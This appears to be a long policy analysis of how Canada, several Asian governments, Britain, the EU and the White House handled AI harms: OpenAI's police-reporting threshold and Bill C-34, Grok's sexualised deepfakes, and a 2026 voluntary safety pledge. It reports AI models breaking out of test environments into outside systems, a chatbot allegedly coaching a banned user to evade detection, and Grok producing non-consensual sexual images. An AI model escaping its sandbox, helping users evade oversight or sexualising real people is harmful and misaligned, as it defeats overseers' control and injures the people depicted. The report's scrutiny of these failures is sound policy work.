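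In February OpenAI told ministers that it would now report such an account, and in November it told a judge that it had been under no obligation to report one. Both statements can be true, and Altman could consistently deny that a duty exists while helping Eby argue for creating one. Still, the two statements suggest that the February letter was a weak commitment, because the company changed its practice but kept the right to change it back.

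McIntyre reported that in mid-November OpenAI's lawyers were also trying to stop the release of thousands of the shooter's messages. The Canadian Press has reported that a California judge ordered the release of most of them, which would give the public more information than ministers got by asking.

The coroner's inquest could do something similar, though slowly. An inquest is a public hearing before a jury of five to seven people, who can recommend changes (BC Coroners Service). *Coroner's Inquest Ordered Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting* (Mackin, 2026) reports that the inquest cannot start until the service finishes its own investigation, and there is no sign of a date. On the question of AI, the inquest also depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, cannot compel an American company to take part, and is counting on OpenAI to cooperate because it is in a company's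 interest to do so (The Canadian Press, 2026).

### What Bill C-34 would require

Eby had asked for a law requiring AI companies to report people planning violence. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), as the government tabled it on 10 June, contains no such requirement. It would set up a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and give operators of large chatbots several related obligations.

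| Subject | What the bill would require | Could the company be fined over it? |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks of suicide, or of killing or badly hurting someone | The chatbot must break off and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff | Yes |
| The chatbot encourages violence | The operator must take adequate measures against it | Yes |
| When to tell the RCMP about a user | The commission must write guidelines | Not for ignoring the guidelines as such |
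| The company's own criteria for telling the police | The company must describe them, "if any", in a digital safety plan | Yes, for leaving them out or misdescribing them |
| How many times it told the police, and which forces | The company must report this in the same plan | Yes |
| Searching conversations for harmful content | Nothing | No |

Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria could comply by stating that it has none, though publishing that would be embarrassing.

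The plan would require a company like OpenAI to disclose the missing number. The commission would receive the full version, including the circumstances of each report to the police. The public version would have to omit those circumstances and anything else that might harm a criminal investigation, but it would normally include the total number of reports and the names of the police forces. Inspectors could demand documents to check the plan, and a false statement to the commission would be an offence. The bill would not punish a company for failing to call the police.

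The guidelines could be more demanding than OpenAI's current practice. They must cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, while OpenAI's published test requires a risk that is "imminent and credible". The bill's wording does not require the risk to be imminent, and in Canadian law suspicion is a lower bar than belief. The invented user from the previous section, with his violent stories, his grudge and his uncle's rifle, would probably meet the bill's test even without the remark about the summer. The commission may still recommend a call only in narrower circumstances.

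The commission would have to publish its draft regulations in the Canada Gazette, the government's official journal, and let people comment. It would have to consult only the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner on the police guidelines. So, oddly, the public would have a right to comment on rules about parental controls, but not on when a chatbot company should report its users to the police.

A duty to report could come later, through either regulations or a review of the act. The bill lets the commission regulate what operators must do when a user expresses an intention to kill, and the wording of that clause does not rule out requiring them to call the police. The drafters do not seem to have intended this, however, because another clause requires the minister to review the act within three years of its coming into force and to recommend whether companies should have a duty to notify. If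 the act came into force in 2027, the review could begin as late as 2030, and Parliament might not see the recommendation until 2031 or later.

The bill provides much stronger enforcement than a letter to a minister. The commission could summon witnesses, compel documents and issue orders with the force of a Federal Court order. It could fine a company up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing breach would count separately. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. Disobeying an order would be an offence, with fines of up to $20 million or 5%. A company that had taken all reasonable care would have a defence.

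The bill also allows for deals. A company could give the commission a written promise, called an undertaking, that names the act and the legal provision concerned, and the commission would then drop its penalty proceedings over that conduct. The commission could publish the text, and breaking the promise would be an offence. Altman and Solomon could have reached much the same bargain under this system, but it would have been in writing.

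The *Safe Social Media Act* is still some way from taking effect. The official record of the bill (Parliament of Canada, 2026) showed no second-reading debate by August. The heritage committee has since heard most of its witnesses, and MediaPolicy.ca reports that one day of testimony remains before the committee turns to amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can decide which amendments pass. The bill then needs Senate approval, a cabinet order to bring it into force, and a new commission. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), the text of his evidence to the committee on 1 December, Geist counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the commission. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, an advocacy group, similarly told Ridder in June that the bill's effect depends heavily on the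 details.

### The argument over police reporting

In a February memo, Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes asked ministers to bring chatbots under the online harms bill immediately, and C-34 does that. Requiring companies to report their users is more contentious than putting chatbots under a regulator. Geist is the most prominent opponent of mandatory reporting, though he supports much of the bill.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a newspaper column written soon after the ministers' meeting, Geist argues that governments can reasonably regulate what chatbots tell people. He opposes a law on what people tell chatbots because it would push companies to watch their users more closely and, if the threshold were low, would send the police to the homes of people who had done nothing. Such a law would also be hard to confine to chatbots, since text messages, emails and cloud documents pass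 through companies too. He would instead require companies to publish their standards and, once a year, the total number of disclosures to the police. If the standards then looked too strict, the government could write uniform ones. He notes that Solomon had to meet with executives to learn how OpenAI's policy worked.

That last observation is damning, and it supports his proposal. The column's weak point is his view that OpenAI should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them. OpenAI says it did follow them in June 2025. If the threshold was the problem, a company can pass Geist's test and still not report the next attacker. Disclosure might still have helped indirectly. Fraser objected to OpenAI's standard almost as soon as he heard about it, and if the company had published details of how it applied the standard in 2024, someone might have objected in time.

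An Epoch Times opinion piece posted on the website of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, criticizes the bill itself more harshly. It predicts that companies facing unclear duties and fines of 3% of revenue will protect themselves by monitoring more conversations and passing more of them to the police. The bill's text only partly supports this prediction. No clause would fine a company for failing to report a user to the police, and one clause states that operators need not look for harmful content. But a chatbot cannot break off a conversation about killing somebody unless software checks for signs of it, so the bill requires some monitoring in practice. Once the software has flagged a user, a cautious legal department with official guidelines will probably lean towards reporting them. The police would then receive more false alarms, without Parliament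 having voted for a duty to report.

The ministers' case is mostly about leverage. At a party convention in April, Solomon recalled telling OpenAI that it must "protect our children or the hammer comes down". In December, Miller told the committee that platforms unable to meet a "minimum basic standard" would be a serious problem for society. OpenAI says it has already fixed its criteria and its detection of banned users. The public has no way to test the claims behind either case.

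If Follman's account of the chats is accurate, the debate has also focused on police referrals when the chatbot's behaviour is probably the more important problem. A call to the RCMP in June 2025 might or might not have changed anything. But a chatbot that coaches a banned user in how to escape notice, and then discusses shootings with her for months, is a product failure. It falls within the part of C-34 that carries fines, which would require operators to take adequate measures against a chatbot encouraging acts that could kill. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, told Ridder in June that Ottawa would need to go further on chatbots' habit of flattering and agreeing with their users.

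### Whether the deal delayed or shaped the bill

There is little sign that OpenAI's promises delayed the law. The government tabled a bill covering chatbots fifteen weeks after OpenAI's letter of 26 February, though it had not committed to covering them before the shooting. In between, it reconvened a Trudeau-era expert panel on online harms because of worries about chatbots, according to The Logic. The only hint of hesitation is Solomon's convention speech in April, in which he did not directly say whether the bill would include chatbots.

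The bill has moved slowly since June for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. Much of the committee's attention has gone to the bill's most contested provisions, the ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hateful content. Chatbot rules in a separate bill might well have moved faster. Pressure for the current bill came from Tumbler Ridge and also from sexualised images produced by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had angered Canadian politicians.

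It is harder to tell whether the deal shaped the bill. JURIST calls the clause on police notification a direct response to Tumbler Ridge, which is surely right, but the government had several possible responses and chose one that looks much more like OpenAI's offer than Eby's demand. OpenAI offered transparency about its reports to the police and "best practices" on when to make them, and C-34 includes disclosure and guidelines. Eby wanted a duty with consequences, which C-34 leaves for a review to consider.

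The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because Geist, who is independent of OpenAI, had also asked for disclosure. The government also had legal reasons for caution. The Department of Justice Canada's Charter statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages, and a law forcing companies to give private conversations to the police would strain that right more than guidelines do. The deal may have influenced ministers less directly, by letting them believe that the urgent part was done once OpenAI had lowered its own threshold, and that a duty to report could wait for the review. Early drafts would show whether they had ever planned such a duty, but cabinet keeps those confidential.

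The committee could still add a reporting duty to the bill when it considers amendments, and Miller has repeatedly said he is open to changes. Until an act is in force, whether OpenAI tells the police about a dangerous user in Canada depends on a policy that the company can change at any time.

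## How governments answered Grok's sexualised images

Canada had no chatbot law to fall back on when it negotiated with OpenAI. A month earlier, several governments had used what legal power they had over Grok to respond to its sexualised images. Their methods differed, which allows a rough comparison.

From late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network, X, could tell Grok, the chatbot built into it by Musk's AI company, xAI, to alter photos of real people. Huge numbers of them asked it to undress women or, in some cases, children, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that Grok made 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000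 images to about three million sexualised images in 11 days. That total included roughly 23,000 images of children, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok on X to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that Grok on X would no longer let any user edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would use geoblocking to stop Grok making such images in countries where they are illegal. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reported that week that the stand-alone Grok Imagine app was still producing explicit images.

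### The three countries that blocked Grok

Indonesia was the first country to block access to Grok, on 10 January. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity, according to VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*.

Malaysia followed a day later. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards and citing the country's communications act, according to TechNode Global (2026). In a statement carried by Bernama, the national news agency, the commission complained that X's replies of 7 and 9 January mostly covered how users could report bad images and ignored the risks in the tool's design. It also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, without explaining what those would involve (The Sun Malaysia, *Malaysia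 lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026).

The Philippines announced its ban on Grok on 15 January under its Cybercrime Prevention Act. The telecoms regulator cut off access within 24 hours of the request.

All three governments had restored access by early February.

| Country | Blocked | Restored | What X or xAI promised | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | From 1 February | In a letter to the minister, "concrete steps" to improve the service and prevent abuse | Ministry to test the measures and block again if they fail |
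| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | At a meeting, that the required safeguards were already in place | Continued monitoring, and action under existing law |
| Philippines | 15 January | 21 January | To remove image and content manipulation, and all pornography | Close monitoring |

On 11 January, Malaysia's communications commission said that its block on Grok would stay until X had implemented effective safeguards, in particular for women and children. Twelve days later, it lifted the block on X's word that it had installed them. The commission said after a meeting that "X has confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented" (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)). Newswav's *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* quotes a more candid phrase from the same statement, "initial confirmations".

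The promise made to the Philippines was the broadest. The country's cybercrime centre said the Grok AI app had contacted it and stated that it "will no longer use any content manipulation" (Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026)). Taken literally, this means Grok would stop editing pictures in the Philippines altogether, even for harmless requests such as brightening a photo. The centre also said that xAI would tailor Grok for the local market, according to Marketing-Interactive. On 21 January, Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reported that officials still expected a formal meeting with xAI to settle the terms and timing of Grok's return. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Information and Communications Technology lifted access restriction* (2026) dates the end of both the block and the department's investigation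 to the same day. Unless the meeting was arranged and held within hours, the Philippines restored access before settling the terms.

Indonesia was the most demanding of the three. X had to put its commitment in writing, and the ministry said it would check the measures itself. In VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*, Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, says Grok's return is conditional and open to evaluation at any time. But none of the three governments appears to have published any test results.

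These promises were informal assurances, like OpenAI's to Canada, but the governments receiving them had much more leverage. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute for international studies, noted that all three governments presented their restrictions as conditional and corrective. Fraser, Canada's justice minister, could only threaten a law that did not yet exist, while an official in Manila or Jakarta who thought xAI had broken its promises could have Grok blocked again by the next day.

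### Britain's investigation

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, was also quick at first. It contacted X on 5 January and gave the company until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023.

The act places duties on platforms rather than banning particular posts. Platforms must assess the risk that people in Britain will see illegal content, update that assessment before making a significant change to the service, take proportionate steps to prevent such content, and remove it swiftly. Illegal content includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Platforms must also protect children from pornography. Adding an image editor that undresses people on request looks like a significant change, so one of Ofcom's questions is whether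 X reassessed the risk first.

Ofcom gathers evidence through formal information requests, which a company must answer accurately and completely or risk a fine. If the evidence gives reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties, Ofcom issues a provisional notice, and X replies in full before Ofcom decides. Ofcom can order changes and fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can seek to have internet providers block the site, the sanction Indonesia imposed in January, but in Britain this requires a court order.

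When X announced its changes in mid-January, Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open. On 3 February Ofcom announced that its investigation did not extend to xAI, because the act limits what it can do about images that a stand-alone chatbot creates. It could look only at whether X had dealt with the risk of the images spreading on its network (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026)). This was a serious gap, because the most explicit material was coming from the stand-alone product. Canada's chatbot bill, by contrast, would regulate chatbots directly.

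The second reduction came on 14 October. Ofcom had found that some accounts without verified ages could still reach pornography on X, although it said this was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside its questions about X's duties to protect children, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026)). This was a small bargain within a formal investigation, though Ofcom kept the right to return to those questions.

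At that point, nine months into its investigation, Ofcom had issued no provisional notice, but it said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. Six days later its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X was a good early example of a company that "has changed", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). That may be true, but it was an odd thing for the chair to say about X while Ofcom was still investigating it.

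### The European Union's proceedings

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their services (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok, and whether it submitted a special risk report before launching features that would greatly change its risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). As in Britain, the company can reply to preliminary findings before the Commission decides. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

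In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reviews the three annual risk reports that X had already submitted. None of them mentions Grok as a risk, and one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a closely related system, and wants the Commission to make clear that platforms cannot leave built-in services out of their assessments. On that reading, Europe already had a binding rule, with large penalties, that was meant to catch this kind of problem before launch. X still left Grok out, and the Commission opened its case only after the images had spread.

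By 3 December the EU investigation had produced no outcome, and the Commission's speed in another case suggests that this is normal. On the same day it published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive around August 2028, so a final decision in 2027 would be quick. However, one case is a poor basis for a forecast, and the Commission may give child abuse images priority over scam advertisements.

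The Digital Services Act, which has absorbed an older voluntary code on hate speech, also leaves room for negotiation. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's own plan to correct violations in an earlier, separate case, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

### Whether Grok still made the images

Outsiders tested Grok several times after X's announcements, and the answer depended on where they looked.

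AI Forensics, a European research group, sampled 20,000 images that Grok posted on X from 25 December to 1 January and found that about half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10% (AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026)). This is good evidence of a real change on X. However, the share had already fallen by the time X announced its ban on editing real people, so much of the drop must have an earlier cause, perhaps the limit to paying users. The group could still obtain full nudity and sexual acts on Grok's own website and app. On 19 January it was still finding generated images of people who appeared to be minors.

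Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested Grok by uploading fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often told it that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

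The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a drop that size could easily be chance with so few prompts. The comparison with the other chatbots is much more informative, because it shows that a company could prevent these images if it wanted to. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so their figures do not cover the worst material. One of the successful requests came from a reporter in London, who asked for a picture of a shy colleague in a bikini. X had promised to block such pictures only where they were illegal, and did not say which countries it thought that included.

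In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos, including deepfakes of celebrities and at least one politician (*Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women*, 2026). The links were ones users had chosen to share, so the count does not show how often Grok refuses. xAI removed the links after WIRED contacted it, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

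In February and March, Ofcom ran its own audit of X and Grok on X, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert (2026)). Ofcom's October update contains no figures on how often Grok produced illegal images.

### Comparing the two routes

Governments that blocked Grok moved faster than those that opened formal investigations, mostly because they finished sooner. Malaysia took eight days from its first notice to its block, and Ofcom took seven from first contact to a formal investigation. But Malaysia had finished with the matter, at least publicly, by 23 January, while Britain and the EU were still investigating in the autumn. The blocks also covered more, since they applied to Grok itself, and Ofcom had no power over Grok outside X.

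The formal route allows stronger verification in principle. X runs little legal risk if it misleads a minister in a meeting, but Ofcom can fine it for giving a false answer. The public has gained little from this so far, because the answers in Ofcom's files are not public. Nearly everything outsiders know about whether the safeguards worked comes from journalists and research groups.

X made a measurable promise to a regulator in a separate matter. In May, it told Ofcom that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and assess 85% of them within 48 hours (News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026)). Its first quarterly report, in October, showed that it had met the speed targets, although Ofcom still had concerns about how X handled the content (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*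 (2026)). No government obtained anything similar on Grok. A comparable target would have been a maximum share of test prompts that produce a sexualised picture of a real person, which the Reuters reporters showed nine people can measure in a few days.

The formal route may have more lasting effects, but they have been slow to appear. An Ofcom or Commission decision would set out what every large platform must do before adding an image generator, whereas xAI's promise to Manila binds only xAI. The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools under its AI Act, and the ban has applied since the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not enforced its existing rules. That is a reasonable criticism of the Commission, but the ban targets the tools themselves, while the Digital Services Act case concerns how a platform manages risk.

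None of this shows which route made X change. X introduced the limit to paying users on 9 January, the day of Ofcom's deadline and two days before Malaysia's block. The 14 January announcement came after two blocks and the opening of the British case, amid public anger in many countries. The restriction on editing images of real people applied everywhere on X, so people in countries that had done nothing also benefited. The Reuters figures don't settle the question either, because none of the testers was in Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines, where Grok may have behaved differently.

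xAI's Philippine promise is the effect most likely to have come from a block alone, because xAI made it for one country and went further than it had on X. Anyone in Manila could test whether xAI kept the promise by uploading a photo of themselves and asking Grok to change it, but nobody seems to have published the result of such a test.

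## The White House pledge signed by AI companies in September 2026

Britain and the European Union could investigate X over Grok because they already had laws covering online platforms. The United States has no federal law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, so when such models began getting into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, the White House settled for promises from AI companies.

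The federal government already relied on voluntary agreements to test AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a small Commerce Department office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine their new models before release. According to the accounting firm EY, the Trump administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give the center early access to their models. Government testers can tell a company their concerns about a model, but they cannot stop its release.

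A June executive order formalized these reviews but ruled out mandatory licensing, under which a company would need the government's permission to release a model. According to EY, the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and the industry raised concerns about innovation.

Starting in July, AI companies reported that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four such cases at Anthropic, where models had reached the internet from a test environment. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. By mid-September, industry leaders were asking for regulation, and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described their warnings running into "political intransigence" in Washington. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*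 (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that the Senate Commerce Committee was holding bipartisan talks, which OpenAI supported more than other companies did.

In Washington, companies were asking for a law and the president did not want one, whereas in Ottawa, ministers threatened OpenAI with a law.

### What the six companies signed

On 29 September Trump hosted the executives for lunch, then published their agreement on Truth Social, his social network, as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump signed an order the same day requiring federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence".

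The document has one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, and Altman gave a speech at the company's developer conference that day. Trump also signed. The six companies do not include Microsoft or Amazon, though Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch.

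Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the pledge. The pledge opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which leaves little for a regulator to do, and then lists four "layers of controls and audits".

On internal controls, each company pledges to monitor what its models can do and how well they keep to their intended goals, during training and after release. The pledge mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Each company also pledges to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the most testable commitment in the document and plainly a response to the summer's incidents. If a signatory's model breaks into someone's network again, the company will have trouble arguing that it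 kept its word. But the pledge doesn't require companies to report break-ins, so outsiders may not learn of one.

Each company will "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. The company decides how much power the team gets.

Each company will work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This wording limits the audit considerably, because it does not require the auditor to assess whether the controls are adequate. Suppose a company decides that its software will check one in every hundred commands its AI agents run, and an agent then breaks into an outside system using unchecked commands. The auditor would find that the control operated as intended, even if the company should have checked more commands. The clause also does not specify who counts as independent or who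 pays for the audit.

An independent board committee will receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and will make sure problems get fixed. How independent the committee can be varies by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors who would sit on it.

Beyond the four layers, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They also accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, and committed to them in the meantime. The pledge sets no deadlines for these commitments and no penalties for breaking them. The auditors report their findings to the company's own board, not to the government or the public.

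The four layers closely resemble the way large companies check their accounts. Managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm tests them again, and a board committee hears from all of them. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress made much of this compulsory for listed companies in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which also created a body to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The AI companies have adopted the structure without the inspection body or the criminal penalties.

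### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), compared it to a constitution. "Morally binding" accurately describes an informal assurance, but the comparison fails because a court can strike down a government's act for breaching a constitution, while no court can order Google to appoint an auditor because of this pledge. American law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gave something in return or relied on it to its detriment, and the government promised nothing in the text.

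Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, the one agency with an obvious tool against a company that misleads the public about its safety practices.

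Trump said he trusted the companies because they are run by "outstanding people" and because their models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. The second reason conflicts with the pledge, in which the companies agree to let outsiders examine their controls, and with the government's testing agreements.

The signatories and the White House also differ on what the pledge leads to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which sounds more like a final step.

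### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

Earlier the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's main terms. The board would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

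Warner asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the request. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the growing "patchwork" of state AI laws, stressed the race with China, and said Congress should not legislate hastily or through a closed process.

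Cruz's last objection has some merit. The bill did not yet have a number, and passing it by unanimous consent would have skipped the hearings, amendments and debate that make a statute better than a private deal. But senators often request unanimous consent to put an opponent's objection on the record, and Warner almost certainly did not expect the bill to pass that afternoon. Cruz said he was working on his own bill on catastrophic AI risk with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

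The pledge probably did not cause the objection. Warner made his request before the White House released the document, and none of the reasons Roll Call attributes to Cruz concerns it. The pledge more clearly helped Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Outside the White House, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of review, and promised only that lawmakers would "continue to assess". He also told reporters that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. If Johnson did not want to legislate, the pledge gave him a better reason not to, though he would have found another without it.

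Warner's bill does not seem to have advanced since. Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored it, wanted the Senate to take up the issue after the November elections. That session is now under way, with no sign of a vote. On the day of the pledge, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing of models before release and said he would introduce a bill on AI companies' liability. The six companies do not seem to have published a joint account of their progress on the four layers, and the pledge does not require one.

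### The argument over self-policing

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the pledge in many ways a positive step and a path towards a self-regulation standard, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Huang said that safety and innovation do not conflict, because safety "is how trust is earned". Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, doubted that one meeting could solve the problem, but thought Washington could find out which self-imposed rules the industry would accept and turn them into some kind of certification, as international bodies do for quality management.

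Tillis's argument is the most persuasive of these. He treats the pledge as a first draft, and companies that disagree loudly about AI risk have at least signed the same one. If all six have an auditor and a board committee by next year, Congress could make both compulsory with little opposition. The weakness in his argument is that nobody will know whether the companies have met these conditions.

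Schatz questioned whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves when doing so might lower their share price. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a valuation of more than $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman, however, said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Still, the fourth layer, a board committee, doesn't remove the conflict Schatz described, because its directors owe duties to the companies' shareholders.

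Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Of these, the race is the hardest for a pledge to change, because each company promised to check its own models, and a company that takes longer to do so still falls behind its faster competitors.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, executives called for faster testing in the emails behind the story, and the testing went ahead without the right security checks. Critics can cite this as evidence against self-policing. Supporters can point out that the second and fourth layers address this failure, since executives would find it harder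 to ignore a team whose warnings go to a board committee. OpenAI had a comparable problem in June 2025, when staff who wanted to call the Canadian police about Van Rootselaar could not persuade the company's leaders. It is unknown whether a board would have decided differently in either case.

### The antitrust problem

Under the four layers, each company acts alone, which carries little legal risk. The promise to meet regularly and agree on standards carries more because the signatories are competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds almost automatically, chiefly agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others, including agreements on technical standards, by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

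The six companies could probably agree on a common test for hacking ability without breaking antitrust law. If they agreed not to release any model above a certain level of ability before next summer, a customer could argue that they had conspired to keep better products off the market. The second agreement might do much more for safety, and it is closer to what Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, has been asking for. The pledge contains no promise to slow anything. Antitrust law may be part of the reason, although Trump's wish to press ahead is enough to explain it.

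A good motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. A government's signature does not protect the companies either, because only Congress can grant an exemption from federal antitrust law.

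In 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the first Trump administration was planning. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into the four companies, then closed it early in 2020 without taking action. No one showed that the companies had broken the law, but the inquiry probably made other carmakers more hesitant to join.

Antitrust law can also stop companies from jointly holding back safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had delayed cleaner cars by using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop them. The carmakers settled through a consent decree. AI companies that meet to agree on best practices could slow safety improvements in the same way, without quite intending to, if the most careful of them lowers its standards to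 a level that all six can accept.

A statute avoids most of this antitrust problem. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another, and American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law. The antitrust problem is therefore an unusually good reason to prefer a rule to a joint pledge, because it applies even if every signatory is sincere.

### How companies did on the 2023 commitments

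All of the six companies except xAI had made promises to the White House before. In July 2023, seven AI companies gave President Biden voluntary commitments. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple signed in 2024 (The White House, 2024).

The 2023 companies promised to:

- test their models before release, using outside experts as well as staff;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
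- protect unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
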